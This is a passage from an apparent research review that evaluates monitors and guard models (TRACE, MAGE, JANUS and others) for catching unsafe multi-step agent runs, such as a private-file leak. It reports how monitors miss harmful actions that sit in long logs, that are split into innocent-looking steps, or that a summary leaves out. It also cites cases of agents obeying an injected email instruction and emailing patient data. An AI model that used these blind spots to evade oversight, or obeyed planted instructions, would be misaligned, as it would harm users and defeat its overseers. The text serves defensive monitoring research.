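| TRACE | 91.6% | 92.1% | 93.4% | 70.1% | 71.2% | 69.5% |

The first three columns give little evidence about combining distant steps. R-Judge's records average two or three turns, and its test split has about 85 records, so a 1-point lead amounts to less than one record. On two smaller, older models, fine-tuning beat TRACE on R-Judge by 7 and 10 points in single runs. TRACE's large gain on ASSEBench may come partly from more stable training, since fine-tuning's results varied far more between random seeds.

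The last three columns are better evidence. TRACE's lead over MAGE grows from 9 points on sparse evidence to 20 on compositional evidence, and the published error margins make chance an unlikely explanation. Its lead over fine-tuning grows only from 13 to 18 points, an increase well within those margins. So TRACE combines evidence better than a short written memory does, but its advantage over a fine-tuned reader could be general and have little to do with combining evidence. TRACE still missed 39% of the unsafe texts with compositional evidence. The leak would probably not be in this test, because it fits two of the types.

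The ablations don't settle the question. Removing the compressed state reduced accuracy on R-Judge from 93.4% to 47.9%, but it left an untrained reader with a linear classifier on top, so the drop mainly shows that the learning happens in the compressor. Replacing the learned query vectors with random ones reduced accuracy on ASSEBench from 91.6% to 70.8%.

A swap test is more informative. Hong and colleagues replaced each trajectory's compressed state with one from another trajectory that had the same label and a similar length, and accuracy on Pre-Ex-Bench fell from 92.1% to 82.5%. If $S$ contained only a verdict, the swap should not have reduced accuracy, so the reader must use something specific to the trajectory. However, shuffling the 16 vectors, which removes no content, cut accuracy to 86.3%, so part of the loss may come from giving the reader an unfamiliar input. It would also help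 to swap in states with the opposite label, to see how often the verdict follows $S$, and to train the same adapters on a single model with no reader.

Two of TRACE's published mistakes resemble the leak. In one, an agent reads an email containing an instruction to send the user's future flights to another address, then looks up the flights and sends them. In the other, an agent searches a clinical system for everyone with Huntington's disease and emails the list. TRACE classified both runs as safe, although only a few steps separate looking up the private data from sending it. Two chosen examples don't give an error rate, but they show that a detector can see both steps and still fail to recognise what they mean together.

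Hong and colleagues' length test also doesn't measure whether a method can link steps that are far apart. They cut long texts into paragraphs of about 100 words and added them from most to least relevant to the safety problem, up to more than 8,000 words. TRACE's score fell from about 79% to 76%, MAGE's from 78% to 55%, and fine-tuning's to below 50%. Because this order puts the important paragraphs together at the start, the test measures only how well a method copes with added text that is less relevant.

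### Reading the whole run

The simplest way to combine steps is to give a language model the complete log and ask for a verdict. *AgentHazard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of this with four small guard models, which classify text as safe or unsafe. Its tasks split a harmful goal into steps that look legitimate individually. The guards flagged 1 to 4% of the tasks when given only the first step, and 15 to 27% when given all the steps joined together. Even this modest improvement may not come from combining steps, because one of the later steps may have looked suspicious by itself, and Feng and colleagues didn't score those separately. The guards also read descriptions of the steps, not logs of executed runs.

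Larger models do better but become less accurate as the log gets longer. *Classifier context rot* measured how often Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro overlooked a harmful action in a coding log. They missed 2 to 30 times as many harmful actions when 800,000 tokens of ordinary activity came first, and detection was worst when the action was in the middle of the log. Each harmful action occupied one short stretch of the log, so the models would probably do worse at detecting a leak that is visible only by connecting two stretches.

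Models' scores fall at much shorter lengths when a task requires combining information from a whole text. On the synthetic half of *Oolong* (2025), Gemini 3 Pro's score fell from 90.9% at 8,000 tokens to 62.4% at 128,000, and GPT-5's fell from 85.6% to 46.4%. Newer models may do better, but they would have to improve a lot to eliminate drops of this size.

*Recursive Language Models* (2025) makes the task harder by asking for every pair of entries that meets a condition, so the work grows with the square of the length. A run of 900 steps has 404,550 pairs. The paper notes that many questions about pairs don't require comparing pairs, because a program can check each entry once and combine the results. For example, a program can check this way whether a private read came before a public post. Checking whether any post repeats something from any private file is harder, but searching the log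 for the posted sentences still avoids most of the comparisons.

Judges that compare or grade agent runs also do worse on long logs. In *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026), their accuracy was fairly stable below 4,000 tokens and dropped sharply above 32,000, where several judges did worse than chance. They often missed a violation at the end of a run if many successful, harmless turns came before it. The post in the leak comes at roughly that point.

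Localisation accuracy falls even more in long runs. In *AgentProcessBench* (2026), judges lost more accuracy on finding the first error than on judging single steps when tested only on the longest quarter of runs. Gemini stayed fairly stable with reasoning enabled but got much worse without it. *DeFA* (2026), which traces dependencies between steps, identified the exact faulty step in 45.8% of Who&When logs with 11 to 32 steps but only 17.2% of those with 33 to 130. When a failure comes from a combination of steps, the correct answer is also unclear, because an annotator could mark the read, the post or both.

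To prevent the leak, the monitor has to judge the proposed post before the agent sends it, using the first 899 steps. *JANUS* (Xiong, Hao and colleagues, 2026) trains one model both to forecast what the agent will do next and to judge the steps so far together with that forecast, with the aim of acting earlier. Across four benchmarks, it improved protection by an average of 15.9 points over other guards, and agents completed 5.1 points more of the harmless tasks. At step 30 of the leak, though, there is little evidence to base a forecast on, and a guard that stopped every agent that might later post something would block a lot of harmless work.

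### What summaries lose

A developer can keep each input short by having a language model summarise every segment of, say, 30 steps and then judge the 30 summaries together. But the model summarises steps 1 to 30 without seeing step 900, so it may omit details that matter later. For example, "The agent reviewed customer feedback" is a good summary of the read, but it omits that the file was private and leaves out the sentences that later appear in the post.

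MAGE's written memory has the same difficulty, and its results fit this explanation. MAGE did 12 points worse on compositional than on sparse evidence, whereas TRACE did about equally well on both. For a run of 900 steps, a memory of 512 tokens has room for about half a token per step. MAGE's results are only indirect evidence about segment summaries, which can be much longer in total and don't overwrite each other.

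A judge can't recover what the summary leaves out. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, tested the extreme case in which a judge sees only the user's request and the agent's final reply. He inserted single faults into correct runs of a simulated support desk. For four types of fault that left the reply unchanged, the judge flagged 34 to 76% of the faulty runs, but it flagged the corresponding clean runs equally often because its input was identical. When the same model saw the steps and was told to check each one, it caught every fault of these types and flagged none of 100 clean runs. Single faults are easier to detect than combinations, but the same paired comparison can be used to test summaries. A tester can take a leaking run, change only the source of the posted sentences, and see whether the verdict changes.

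For leaks, a structured record is likely to work better than a general summary. The monitor can list every private source the agent opens, with its step number, and search those sources in the original log whenever the agent is about to publish something. Because the search happens at step 900, when the material to be published is available, the monitor doesn't have to predict at step 30 which details will matter. This only works for combinations that the developer has anticipated, so the rule for private files would not stop the agent that books a hot tub for a pregnant client.
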